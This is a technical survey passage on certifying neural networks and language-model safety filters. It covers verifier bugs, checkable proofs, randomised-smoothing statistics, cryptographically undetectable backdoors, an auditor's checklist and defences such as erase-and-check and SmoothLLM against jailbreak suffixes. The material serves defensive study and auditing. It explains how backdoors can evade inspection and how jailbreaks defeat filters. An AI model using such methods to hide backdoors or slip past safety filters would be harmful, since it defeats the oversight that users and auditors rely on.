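More seriously, these 225 instances can reveal false alarms but not false certificates, because a program that returned "robust" every time would get a perfect score on them. Troxell and colleagues found a false certificate only when they separately tested networks they knew to be non-robust. An open-source verifier, which they do not name, had to check several ways a property could fail, such as class B winning or class C winning. One of its routines returned only the last result, so if B could win but C could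 not, the verifier reported the network safe. The developers have since fixed the bug.

### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier that writes out its proof need not be trusted at all, provided that a simpler program can check the proof. Isac, Barrett and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), added this ability to Marabou. For the small network used earlier, y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) with x in [−1, 1], a proof that y is never 0 or less needs three lines:

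- ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2
- ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2
- ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≥ 1.5, if y ≤ 0

Adding the first two gives ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ 1, which contradicts the third. A checker only has to confirm each inequality and do the addition, and it can use exact fractions. After branch and bound, the proof has one such contradiction for every case, so a difficult problem can have an enormous proof. The checker also confirms that the cases cover the whole region.

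In tests on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, Isac and colleagues produced proofs in almost all cases with little extra computation. The competition does not yet require proofs, though Ladner and colleagues list requiring them as a longer-term goal. Even a checked proof applies to the network as computed in exact real arithmetic, so the allowance for rounding error is still necessary.

### One failure probability, many inputs

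Certifying 10,000 inputs by randomised smoothing at α = 0.001 produces up to 10 false certificates on average. These raise the reported certified accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points on average, but even one makes it false to claim that every certificate holds.

Dividing α by the number of inputs limits the probability of a false certificate anywhere in the set. With α = 10⁻⁷ for each of 10,000 inputs, that probability is at most 0.001. The certified radii shrink only slightly. At σ = 0.5 with 100,000 samples, the largest possible radius falls from about 1.91 to about 1.80, and the radius for an image with 99% agreement falls from about 1.15 to 1.13.

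The number of inputs a deployed system will receive isn't known in advance. The system can allow the k-th input a failure probability of 0.001/(k(k + 1)), because these probabilities never add up to more than 0.001, however long it runs. The ceiling for the 10,000th input is then about 1.74.

A developer can also raise the failure probability from 0.1% to as much as 2% by certifying the same input 20 times with different random numbers and keeping the best result. The finished certificate does not show the other 19 runs. The random numbers themselves can also be bad. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, in *Machine Learning Needs Better Randomness Standards* (2024), hid an attack on smoothing in a random number generator, and the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards agency, did not detect it.

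### When the developer may be dishonest

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) describe two kinds of undetectable backdoor. The first uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier treats part of its input as a signed message and changes its answer if the signature is valid. Otherwise it behaves like the original. Someone who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to detect the backdoor. Access to the weights reveals the signature check, but a verifier would still have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor, and will probably time out.

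The second kind withstands inspection of the weights. It applies to networks whose first layer computes cosines of randomly weighted sums of the input. The malicious trainer draws those weights so that a small step in one secret direction shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of every cosine and flips the prediction. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can tell these weights from ordinary random weights, even given the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar result for ReLU networks with one random hidden layer, but not for deep networks trained in the usual way.

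As the opening section explained, an efficient sound verifier can certify neither the honest network nor the backdoored one, so no such verifier can be useful on arbitrary networks. This limits what a buyer can learn from the weights alone, and the lack of a certificate is not evidence of dishonesty.

The argument does not apply to a network delivered with a proof, because it covers only verifiers that see the network by itself. A developer who trained for verifiability can supply a proof that would be hard to find from scratch but is easy to check, just as factoring 8,051 takes some work but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The developer of a backdoored network cannot supply a valid proof, because the statement to be proved is false. Some designs need no separate proof document. For a network with orthogonal layers, the buyer can check orthogonality by multiplying each matrix by its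 transpose. A buyer who accepts only networks with a checkable proof will turn away many honest ones, but will not accept a backdoor within the certified region, except the kind that Szász and colleagues built, which leaves the proof valid and acts only through rounding.

Smoothing avoids the problem, because its certificate concerns only the vote and holds even if f has a backdoor.

Later work has extended both attack and defence. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues hide backdoors in much more general networks, even from people who have the weights. Their method requires the developer to scramble the network cryptographically before release, so a buyer can guard against the attack by refusing scrambled networks.

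Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), remove some backdoors without detecting them. If the true answer is a linear function L, then L(x) = L(x + r) − L(r) for any r. The user can therefore pick r at random and query the model at x + r and r instead of at x, so the model never receives the attacker's chosen input. Averaging the results over many choices of r corrects the model's occasional errors. The method requires an assumption about the true labels, for example that they are close to a linear or polynomial function, and there is no known reason to believe this about labels for photographs.

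### A checklist for an auditor

1. Obtain the exact claim: the weights file, the inputs, the distance measure and the radius, plus σ, the number of samples and α for smoothing. Compare a cryptographic hash of the certified file with the deployed one.
2. Ask which precision, library, hardware and batch size the deployed system uses, and whether the order of addition can vary. Reject a proof that ignores rounding unless its smallest margin exceeds a computed allowance.
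3. Search the weights for very large values that cancel. An honest network rarely needs them.
4. Attack the deployed implementation inside the certified regions. One success refutes the certificate.
5. Test the verifier on known robust and known non-robust networks, using the same architecture and the same form of property as the real case.
6. If the verifier produces proofs, check them with an independent program. Where there are too many, check a random sample: if 5% were invalid, 60 checks would find at least one with 95% probability.
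7. If it doesn't, run a second verifier that uses a different method and investigate every disagreement.
8. For a Lipschitz network, recompute each layer's bound from the stored weights and round upwards.
9. For smoothing, rerun the certification with your own random numbers and with noise on a fixed grid. Fix the number of samples beforehand, count every attempt and divide α among all the inputs.
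10. If you have no reason to trust the developer, treat every input without a checked certificate as unprotected, however well the network does in tests.

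## Comparing the guarantees and choosing a method

A sound certificate can still be useless if it covers a different model from the one in service or a kind of change that no attacker would make. The four main approaches differ in both the model and the kinds of change they cover.

| | Verifying an ordinary network | Certified training, then verification | Lipschitz network | Randomised smoothing |
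|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object certified | The network as it stands | A network trained to make proofs easier | A network built to limit how fast its output changes | The majority vote over noisy copies |
| Guarantee | Deterministic | Deterministic | Deterministic | Probabilistic |
| Distance measure | Mostly ℓ∞, also other properties | ℓ∞ | Mostly ℓ2, or ℓ∞ with special neurons | ℓ2 or ℓ1, weak for ℓ∞ |
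| Access needed | Weights and architecture | Weights and control of training | Control of design and training | Answers to queries |
| Change to the model | None | New weights | New architecture and weights | Noise and a vote at every prediction, usually with noise training or a denoiser |
| Cost per input | Seconds to hours | Up to about 17 minutes in most studies | One run | 2,000 to 100,000 runs |
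| Largest scale shown | 138 million parameters, on 18 properties | ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | ImageNet, 2 billion parameters | ImageNet, about 860 million parameters including the denoiser |
| Failure to certify | A counterexample, or a timeout that settles nothing | The same, with fewer timeouts | The margin is too small for the bound, but the network may be robust | The vote is too close or the sample too small, but the smoothed classifier may be robust |

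### Testing a model or replacing it

Verification of an ordinary network checks a model that someone already wants to use, while the other three approaches certify a model altered to make it certifiable. Brau and colleagues similarly classify formal verification as a method that certifies a network without making it more robust, whereas Lipschitz networks and smoothing do both.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the image classifier it already runs is robust. Verification might produce a counterexample, which the staff can examine and test. Smoothing would give them a guarantee about a voting system that they don't run. They could switch to that system, but they would have to measure its accuracy and run the classifier many times per scan.

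Replacing the model is often worthwhile because verifiers can certify so few predictions of ordinary networks. *CTBENCH* (2024), the paper on the CTBench training library, reports an example on MNIST at ℓ∞ radius 0.1. An adversarially trained network had 99.5% clean accuracy and 99.0% accuracy under attack, but the verifier certified none of the first ten images, given 1,000 seconds for each. A network trained with interval bounds had 98.3% certified accuracy, and its clean accuracy was 98.9%, only 0.6 points lower than the adversarially trained network's.

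Training has to match the certification method. Li and colleagues found that networks trained for one method often do badly under another. A network trained on noisy images may have many unstable neurons and loose linear bounds, which make it hard to verify. A network trained for tight bounds has not been trained to classify noisy images.

By contrast, *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) reports that interval-bound training fails on CIFAR-10 and recommends adversarial training for complex images. These findings are open to doubt because the paper's MNIST figures are inconsistent. It reports verifying 18% of images at radius 0.01 and 78% at radius 0.08 for the same network. A proof at 0.08 also covers 0.01, so the share cannot rise with the radius, and a fresh random sample of 512 images cannot explain a 60-point difference. The same doubt applies to the paper's largest result, proofs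 for four of ten logistics problems on a network with 105.8 million parameters.

### How much the probability matters

Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high and a lower rate takes far more samples. The claim about samples is weak, because a far stricter failure probability lowers the largest possible radius only slightly with the same number of samples. Deterministic proofs can also be false because of rounding errors or software bugs, and nobody can quantify that risk.

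Computing time is the more serious objection. According to *RRISE* (2026), the standard procedure takes over 1,500 GPU-hours for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Hu and colleagues point out that most studies of smoothing therefore use at most 1,000 images. A certified accuracy near 50% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a difference of one or two points between smoothing methods is weak evidence that one is better.

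### Putting radii on one footing

An ℓ∞ change of size ε moves each of the d input values by at most ε, so its ℓ2 length is at most √(d·ε²) = ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore covers every ℓ∞ change of size up to R/√d.

| Images | Input values | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.1 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2/255 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
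| TinyImageNet | 12,288 | 1/255 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1/255 | 1.52 |

On ImageNet, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers every ℓ∞ change only up to 0.0013, a third of one grey level. Stored pixels change by whole levels, so an attacker who kept within that ℓ∞ limit could not alter an image file. The ℓ2 certificate also covers larger changes to fewer values, such as a change of one grey level in any 16,256 of them, about 11% of the image.

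The conversion is pessimistic because the ball contains far more than the cube inside it. Around a CIFAR-10 image, the ball of radius 0.43 includes images in which a single value has changed by 110 grey levels, whereas an ℓ∞ attacker at 2/255 can change each value by at most two. An adversarial example of this kind limits the ℓ2 radius even though it lies outside the cube. The conversion is exact only if the nearest point on the decision boundary differs from the input by the same amount in every value.

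For a linear classifier, the loss from converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius depends on how the weights are distributed. The classifier in the opening section, with weights 3 and 4, has an ℓ2 radius of 1, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 1/√2, or 0.707. Its true ℓ∞ radius is 0.714, so almost nothing is lost, because the two weights are similar. If only 1% of the inputs had non-zero weights, all of equal size, the true ℓ∞ radius would be ten times the converted one. Smoothing cannot use this sparsity to certify a larger radius, because its certificate must hold for every classifier with the same vote.

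Converting an ℓ∞ certificate to an ℓ2 certificate weakens the guarantee just as much. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius ε guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only ε, because an attacker could put the whole ℓ2 change into one input value. A CIFAR-10 certificate at 8/255 therefore covers ℓ2 changes up to 0.03.

Some papers compare ℓ∞ and ℓ2 results at numerically equal radii. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) does this with accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and certified ℓ2 accuracy, and rightly warns that the ℓ2 certificate does not cover all the ℓ∞ attacks. With 25 input features, for example, an ℓ∞ change of 0.1 can have an ℓ2 length of 0.5.

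### Results at matched radii

The next table gives some of the best certified accuracies for each approach. A dash marks a missing result. The first results column covers networks not trained for verification, including adversarially trained ones.

| Data set and radius | Ordinary network | Certified training | Lipschitz network | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1 | About 0% | 98.3% | – | – |
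| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 1.2% or 42%, depending on the network | 66.0% | 54.1% | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | – | 35.8% | 40.1% | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | – | – | 81.7% | At least 81% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 36/255 | – | – | 41.2% | 56.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | – | – | 22.4% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 | – | – | At most 22.4% | 38.2% |

Several of these figures come from the leaderboard that Li and colleagues compiled from papers published up to August 2022. At that time, the best deterministic result on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 60.5%, compared with 68.2% for smoothing, even though smoothing's figure came from a pessimistic conversion of an ℓ2 result. Certified training has since closed most of the gap. LipNeXt, the largest Lipschitz design, has 55.8% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 108/255. The conversion requires a slightly larger radius, 111/255, so LipNeXt's converted accuracy would be at most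 55.8%.

At 8/255, the best certified accuracy is still the 40.1% from 2022. It was achieved by a Lipschitz network designed for ℓ∞ distance. Each neuron computes ‖x − w‖∞ + b, the ℓ∞ distance from its input to a learned point plus a constant. By the triangle inequality, an ℓ∞ change of size ε in the network's input changes each neuron's output by at most ε, however many of these layers are stacked. Each logit therefore moves by at most ε, so the certified radius is half the margin. None of the leaderboard's five best results at this radius uses smoothing, which would need an ℓ2 certificate of radius 1.74 to cover the ℓ∞ ball.

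On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt and smoothing are about level at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. The leaderboard lists only 65.6% for smoothing at that radius, 16 points below LipNeXt, but it also lists 81% for smoothing at the larger radius of 0.25, and every certificate at 0.25 also holds at 0.14. LipNeXt needed generated training images to match smoothing, and its best result without them is 73.2%.

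On ImageNet, smoothing has a clear lead. Its certified accuracy of 56.1% at radius 36/255 allows a failure probability of 5% per image, so false certificates could account for up to five points on average, but its lead over LipNeXt is 15 points. At radius 1, smoothing with a diffusion denoiser certifies more than twice as many images as LipNeXt. LipNeXt has more parameters, so model size does not explain the difference. Smoothing can start from almost any accurate classifier, whereas a Lipschitz network has to learn under a constraint. Even so, smoothing is no longer the only approach with any certified accuracy on ImageNet, as it was in 2022.

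Several gaps in the table can't be filled with fairly comparable results. The verification competition's proofs for VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, cover 18 selected properties and don't give a certified accuracy. On ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the best network from certified training had 14.1% certified accuracy at 1/255. The equivalent ℓ2 radius on these smaller images is 0.43 instead of 1.52, so this result can't share a row with the full-size ones. Even within certified training, some published results come from fast incomplete verification and others from slow complete verification. When Kaulen and colleagues reran published settings with an incomplete verifier, they had to compare one method with results from a complete verifier, the only ones its authors had reported.

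### Rules of choice

If the network must stay unchanged, verification is the only option, and it needs the weights. Li and colleagues found that precise methods work well on small networks, but that none finishes within a day per input on large ones. The faster methods usually give large ordinary networks a trivial radius.

If retraining is possible, the choice of method should depend on how the input is expected to change. For small ℓ∞ changes to small images, certified training followed by branch and bound is the natural choice, with ℓ∞ Lipschitz networks as the alternative at larger radii. For ℓ2 changes, a Lipschitz network suits systems that must certify every prediction quickly, while smoothing is better if accuracy on large images matters more than speed. If the user can only query the network, smoothing is the only choice.

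Someone who only wants to pick the more robust of two small or medium-sized defended networks can save time by running strong attacks instead of computing certificates. Li and colleagues report that both methods rank such networks in the same order.

### A small controller

For example, a network might read six measurements, each scaled from 0 to 1, and choose one of a few commands. Its designers might want to prove that the command stays the same throughout a region of states, not just near one recorded state.

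Complete verification with input splitting fits this case. Cutting each of the six ranges into four gives 4⁶ = 4,096 boxes, and at a hundredth of a second per box the check takes 41 seconds. (Halving the range of each value in a CIFAR-10 image would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes.) If a box contains a counterexample, the designers learn which state causes the wrong command, and they can correct the network and verify it again.

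Smoothing would be a poor choice. If every state had a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.1, covering the region would take a grid of 13 points per measurement, or 13⁶ (about 4.8 million) states. At 100,000 runs per state, smoothing would need 480 billion runs, and the failure probability would have to be divided among all the states. A Lipschitz controller with the same radius would need only 4.8 million runs, so it is a reasonable fallback if verification of the original network times out. Certified training is another reasonable fallback.

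### An image classifier that can be retrained

For a classifier of small images under ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255, certified training gives about 84% clean and 66% certified accuracy. Smoothing certifies slightly more, 68%, but every prediction then needs a vote over many runs of the network. The choice also depends on when the certificate is needed. A developer who certifies a test set once, before release, can let a verifier run for 1,000 seconds per image. A system that must certify every frame from a camera running at 30 frames a second has only 33 milliseconds for each, so it needs a certificate from a single run. In 2019, a smoothed prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds with 100 runs, even without a certificate.

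The choice is different for full-size images that arrive slowly. Suppose a laboratory processes 1,000 photographs a day and wants certificates at ℓ2 radius 1. If the photographs resembled ImageNet, LipNeXt would correctly classify and certify about 224 of them, with one run per image. A smoothed classifier trained with SmoothAdv would raise that to about 433. At the 110 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues reported, smoothing would take about 31 GPU-hours a day, which is worthwhile if each extra certificate saves a specialist's time. The diffusion denoiser would raise the number to about 524, but each run would take longer.

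### A large model available only through queries

Suppose a company offers an image classifier online at a tenth of a cent per image and answers 20 queries a second. A certificate based on 100,000 samples would cost $100 and take 83 minutes. For small radii, 2,000 samples are enough, which would cost $2 and take 100 seconds.

Before paying for that, the user should test how well the service classifies noisy images. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires the winning class to receive at least 84% of the votes. Sending 100 noisy copies of each of 100 labelled images costs $10, and the share of images on which the correct class gets more than 84 votes roughly predicts the certified accuracy. If the share is low, the user can put a denoiser in front of the service and try again, without the provider's help.

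The certificate stops applying when the company updates the model. It also requires the service's answers to be independent of one another. Random variation in the answers does not invalidate the certificate, but if the service stores earlier queries and these influence later answers, the confidence bound no longer holds.

If a model can only be queried, randomised smoothing can guarantee little protection against small changes to every pixel of a full-size image. At σ = 0.5, certifying against an ℓ∞ change of 1/255 requires the top class to win about 99.9% of the votes, which is unlikely if the model wasn't trained on noisy images.

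## Certifying language models against altered prompts

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can change a pixel by 1/255 of its range but can't change a token by a small amount, so certificates for text count changes instead of measuring their size. Hamming distance is the number of tokens replaced in a text of fixed length, and edit distance also counts insertions and deletions. Some certificates cover only tokens added at the end of a prompt, because many automated attacks work by appending text.

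Even a small edit distance covers many texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token prompt has about 5 million neighbours that differ in one token and 12 trillion that differ in two. Some of these neighbours mean something quite different, since a single edit can remove the word "not". Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *AdaptDel* that edit distance is only a syntactic stand-in for similarity of meaning.

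A chatbot's output is also harder to handle than a classifier's single label, because it may run to several pages and two harmless answers to the same question rarely match word for word. Researchers therefore reduce each answer to a label such as "refused" or "complied", which they assign with a second model or a search for typical phrases. The certificate covers only that label, so it can hold even if a harmful answer is wrongly labelled "refused". Other methods certify a filter that flags harmful prompts before the chatbot answers.

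### Voting on texts with words missing

Randomised smoothing can use random deletion in place of Gaussian noise. The method makes many copies of the text, deletes each token with probability q, classifies what is left of each copy and takes a vote. If an attacker replaces r tokens, the deletions remove all r of them with probability qʳ. When that happens, the remaining text is the same as it would have been without the attack. The share of votes for class A therefore falls by at most 1 − qʳ, and A keeps its majority if

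p_A − (1 − qʳ) > 1/2.

With q = 0.9 and p_A = 0.99, this allows up to six replacements. The limit for insertions is also six, because random deletion removes inserted tokens too. If the attacker only deletes tokens, a similar calculation gives a limit of 37 deletions. The certified edit distance is the smallest of these three limits, which is six. Masking tokens instead of deleting them gives a similar certificate, but only for replacements.

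Useful radii require deleting most of the text. At q = 0.5, the certificate doesn't cover even one replacement. At q = 0.9, a 20-token sentence keeps only about two tokens, which is too few for most tasks, but a 1,000-token article keeps about 100. AdaptDel therefore raises the deletion rate with the length of the text, so that long texts all keep about the same number of tokens. If that number is 20, the rate for the article is 0.98. If 99% of the copies still voted for the right class at that rate, the article's certificate would cover 33 replacements.

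A rate that depends on the input causes the same difficulty as choosing σ separately for each image, because an altered text of a different length gets a different rate. Huang and colleagues prove a bound that allows the two texts to have different rates. Their algorithm then tries every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements that adds up to one edit, then two, and so on, until it finds one that might change the label.

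In tests on RoBERTa, a language model trained to classify reviews, spam and unreliable news, AdaptDel used 4,000 copies per certificate. It raised the average certified radius by over 50% compared with earlier methods, and lowered clean accuracy by at most two percentage points. The median number of texts covered by a certificate reportedly rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 500-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000, that corresponds to only about five more edits, since going from 10 replacements to 11 multiplies the number of texts by about 2 million.

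### Erasing tokens and checking what is left

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, a method that protects a filter for harmful prompts without using a vote. To defend against up to d tokens added at the end of a prompt, it runs the filter on the whole prompt and on each version made by removing the last 1 to d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version.

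Suppose the filter flags a harmful request P. If the attacker appends any suffix of up to d tokens, one of the erased versions is P itself, so erase-and-check rejects the prompt. Therefore, if the filter flags 95% of a set of harmful requests in their original form, erase-and-check rejects at least 95% of them with any such suffix. The guarantee holds for any filter, with no failure probability if the filter is deterministic.

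The guarantee applies only to requests that the filter already recognises. It does not cover a request that an attacker has reworded so that the filter misses it. In practice, appended characters can also change how the software splits the end of the original request into tokens, and erasing whole tokens may then fail to recover P.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add tokens. The table shows how many versions the filter must check when it receives a 100-token prompt.

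| Position of the added tokens | Up to 3 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 298 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 166,751 | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* acknowledges that running time is the main limitation. False alarms are another limitation, because a single mistaken flag rejects a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of versions and its errors were independent, checking 21 versions of each prompt would reject 19% of harmless prompts. Real errors are not independent, since the versions overlap, but the paper reports that accuracy on safe prompts falls as d grows, especially with Llama 2 as the filter.

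### SmoothLLM's vote and the assumption behind it

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) designed SmoothLLM to protect chatbots against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. They had found that automatically generated jailbreaks tend to stop working when a few characters change. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and collects the model's answers. A judge labels each answer as harmful or safe, and SmoothLLM returns an answer that has the majority label. The method slightly reduces the model's performance on ordinary prompts.

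Whether a majority vote makes the defence more reliable depends on how often a single altered copy of the attacker's prompt gets a safe answer. If each of 11 copies independently gets a safe answer with probability 0.8, the majority is safe with probability 0.99. If that probability is 0.4, the majority is safe with probability only 0.25, so the vote is less reliable than a single copy.

SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that an attacker's suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak always fails once k or more characters of the suffix have changed. The probability that a copy is safe is then at least the probability that k or more of the random changes land in the suffix. SmoothLLM needs this assumption because, unlike Gaussian smoothing, it has no bound on how far the vote can fall when the input changes.

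Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that it fails. The share of attacks that still worked declined gradually with k and did not drop to zero. One of their fitted curves for Llama 2 is

0.292·exp(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which never falls below 1.3%. They therefore replace "always fails" with "succeeds with probability at most ε", where ε is a tolerance that the user sets.

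In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, ε is 5% and the goal is to stop at least 95% of attacks. The curve falls below 5% at k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, including the attacker's 100-character suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters at random. At least six of the changes land in the suffix with probability 0.978, so each copy is safe with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 0.93. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest using 10 copies, although by their formula a majority vote over three would be safe with probability above 0.98.

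The weak point is the 5%, which is an average over many attack prompts, whereas the formula needs it to hold for each prompt separately. If 5% of attack prompts still worked after almost any change and the other 95% never did, the average would still be 5%, and the formula would give 99.998% protection with 10 copies. But the vote would fail on the resistant 5% no matter how many copies it used. An attacker who knows about the defence would look for such prompts. Kumarappan and Mehrotra exclude attackers who adapt to the altered copies, and warn that their curves may not apply to other models or attacks. Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM resisted one kind of adaptive attack, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that it would resist others.

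Later versions alter the copies differently. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) uses rewrites that preserve meaning, and supports the method with experiments on three models and three kinds of attack. DR-Smoothing (Lin, Niu and colleagues, *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, 2026) scrambles some of the text and then repairs it, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing, so that the model receives ordinary language.

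Despite its title, the DR-Smoothing paper doesn't guarantee protection against every attack. Its theorem gives the probability of refusal that each altered copy needs for the vote to succeed. The bound is looser than the paper claims. With 11 copies and a 99% target, it requires a probability of 0.96, though an exact calculation shows that 0.81 is enough. To link this probability to the amount of scrambling, the paper assumes that refusals rise at least in proportion to the scrambling, and calls the rate a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant only limits how fast the probability can change, so it cannot ensure that refusals rise at all.

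### Bounds that hold for every prompt in range

A vote over altered prompts can have a true worst-case bound if the proof holds for any base model, as Cohen and colleagues' theorem does for images. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) computes such bounds for text. As in the Gaussian proof, the bound comes from the worst base model consistent with the share of safe answers at the original prompt. Finding that model for text is a knapsack problem, the standard problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a limited space.

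The result covers every prompt within the distance, including those that no known attack would find. But the property is narrow, because an answer counts as safe if the model does not output the word "sure". Models typically open with that word when they comply, but they can comply without it.

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, extend this kind of bound to a filter that reads text and an image together. They study text and image pairs that are harmful only in combination, so separate certificates would miss the problem. The method replaces random tokens in the suffix and adds Gaussian noise to the image. Its certificate covers every suffix of up to d tokens combined with every image change within an ℓ2 radius.

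On 100 examples that at least one method could certify, the average certified suffix was 3.07 tokens, compared with 3.26 for a method that protects only the text. Against replacements anywhere in the text, the averages were 0.33 and 1.02 tokens, respectively. Delattre and colleagues note that changing one or two tokens is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe, so a larger radius may not be desirable. Certification took about 500 seconds per input on a high-end GPU.

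Those radii also depend on an extremely cautious rule, under which the smoothed filter flags an input if the base filter flags more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies, or about one in 22,000. This makes it hard for an attacker to suppress a flag, but it also makes the filter very likely to flag harmless inputs. The certificate covers only "unsafe" labels, so anyone considering the method would need to measure first how many harmless inputs it rejects.

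Two other proposals from 2026 claim guarantees for every replacement within a radius, but their published figures do not establish them. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, show the model a random selection of the user's tokens, hide the rest and take a vote. Let ρ be the probability that a selection includes none of the r tokens that an attacker has replaced. Their theorem certifies r replacements if

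p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ,

but the proof beneath it arrives at p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ), which is stricter.

A model that refuses unless its input contains one secret token shows that the stricter condition is the right one. It refuses every copy of the original prompt, so p_A − p_B = 1. If each copy keeps 70% of the tokens and the attacker puts the secret token into the prompt, 70% of the copies contain it and the vote flips. Here ρ = 0.3, so the theorem requires a lead of only 0.4 and would wrongly certify the prompt. The stricter condition requires a lead of 1.4, which is impossible because the lead cannot exceed 1.

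At this 70% setting, the method cannot certify even one replacement. Cheng and colleagues report an average radius of 14.6 tokens. This is impossible even under their mistaken condition, because 100,000 samples would limit the radius to seven. Showing only 10% of the tokens would allow a valid radius of up to six, but at that setting the model's score on a general-knowledge test falls from 67.9% to 34.2%. The reported fall in successful attacks, from 84.2% to 1.2%, was measured in tests and doesn't depend on the theorem.

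*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces random words with synonyms and reports average radii between 1.16 and 3.51 words for ChatGPT-3.5. Its bound includes a factor for how often a changed word alters the model's answer. In the worst case this factor is 1, but the paper estimates it from the vote on the unaltered text by assuming that two events are independent, which need not hold under attack. The proof also requires the substituted words to be the same for the original and the altered text, but the synonyms depend on the words the attacker chose. Finally, a language model first shortens the text, and the radius counts changes only to the shortened version, even though an edit to the original could change which words remain. The radii are therefore estimates, not certificates for the original prompt.

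### Boxes around sentence embeddings

The verifiers described earlier need inputs that vary continuously. A common way to get these from text is to have another model compute an embedding, a list of numbers, for each sentence. Ideally, sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings. A verifier can then prove that a classifier gives the same label to every point in a region of the embedding space.

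The competition benchmark safeNLP works this way. According to Ladner and colleagues, its designers took each positive sentence in a data set, generated variants by altering the wording, sometimes with a language model, and computed the embeddings with Sentence-BERT. They then drew the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained the embeddings of all the sentence's variants. The verifier has to prove that a small network classifies the whole box correctly. The benchmark has two such networks, one for medical queries and one for questions about whether the user is talking to a robot.

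A proof about a box covers every point in it, including points that no sentence produces. A counterexample may therefore not correspond to anything a user could type. The networks may classify most of the sentences correctly even though most of the benchmark's properties are false. The box may also contain sentences with a different meaning, for which the proved label is wrong.

A box that encloses a set of variants may exclude other sentences with the right meaning. Suppose the box encloses 100 variants and the 30 coordinates vary independently. A new variant from the same source lies between the existing extremes on each coordinate with probability 99/101, so it lies inside the box with probability (99/101)³⁰, or about 55%. A larger box would include more variants, but it would be harder to verify and more likely to contain unrelated sentences.

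*NLP Verification* (2024), whose method produced the benchmark, calls this mismatch the embedding gap and argues that every verification of a language classifier should measure it. Its metrics include the share of regions a verifier can prove, how well the regions capture new sentences with the same meaning, and how often they contain sentences that don't belong. Its method narrows the gap in experiments but cannot close it, because the proof does not cover Sentence-BERT itself. Adding noise to embeddings leaves the same gap, and Huang and colleagues note that the resulting certificates typically do not cover even a single edit to the text.

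## Proving accuracy and bounding rare failures

Most of the certificates described so far cover small changes to one input. Someone deploying a model also wants to know how often it will fail across all the inputs it receives. Random testing can partly show this, and a proof computed from the weights can in principle show more.

### What testing alone can show

If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent random tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives p ≈ 3/n. If n tests produce no failures, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Randomised smoothing uses the same calculation for a unanimous vote.

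After a million tests without a failure, a model's true failure rate could still be as high as three in a million. A model that answers 10 million questions a day could therefore fail 30 times a day. Lowering that upper bound to one failure a day would take 30 million tests without a failure.

The bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. It doesn't cover inputs chosen by an attacker, and any realistic number of random tests would miss an undetectable backdoor. The tests also have to be independent, so a thousand rewordings of ten questions may provide little more evidence than the ten questions would.

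### Compact proofs of accuracy

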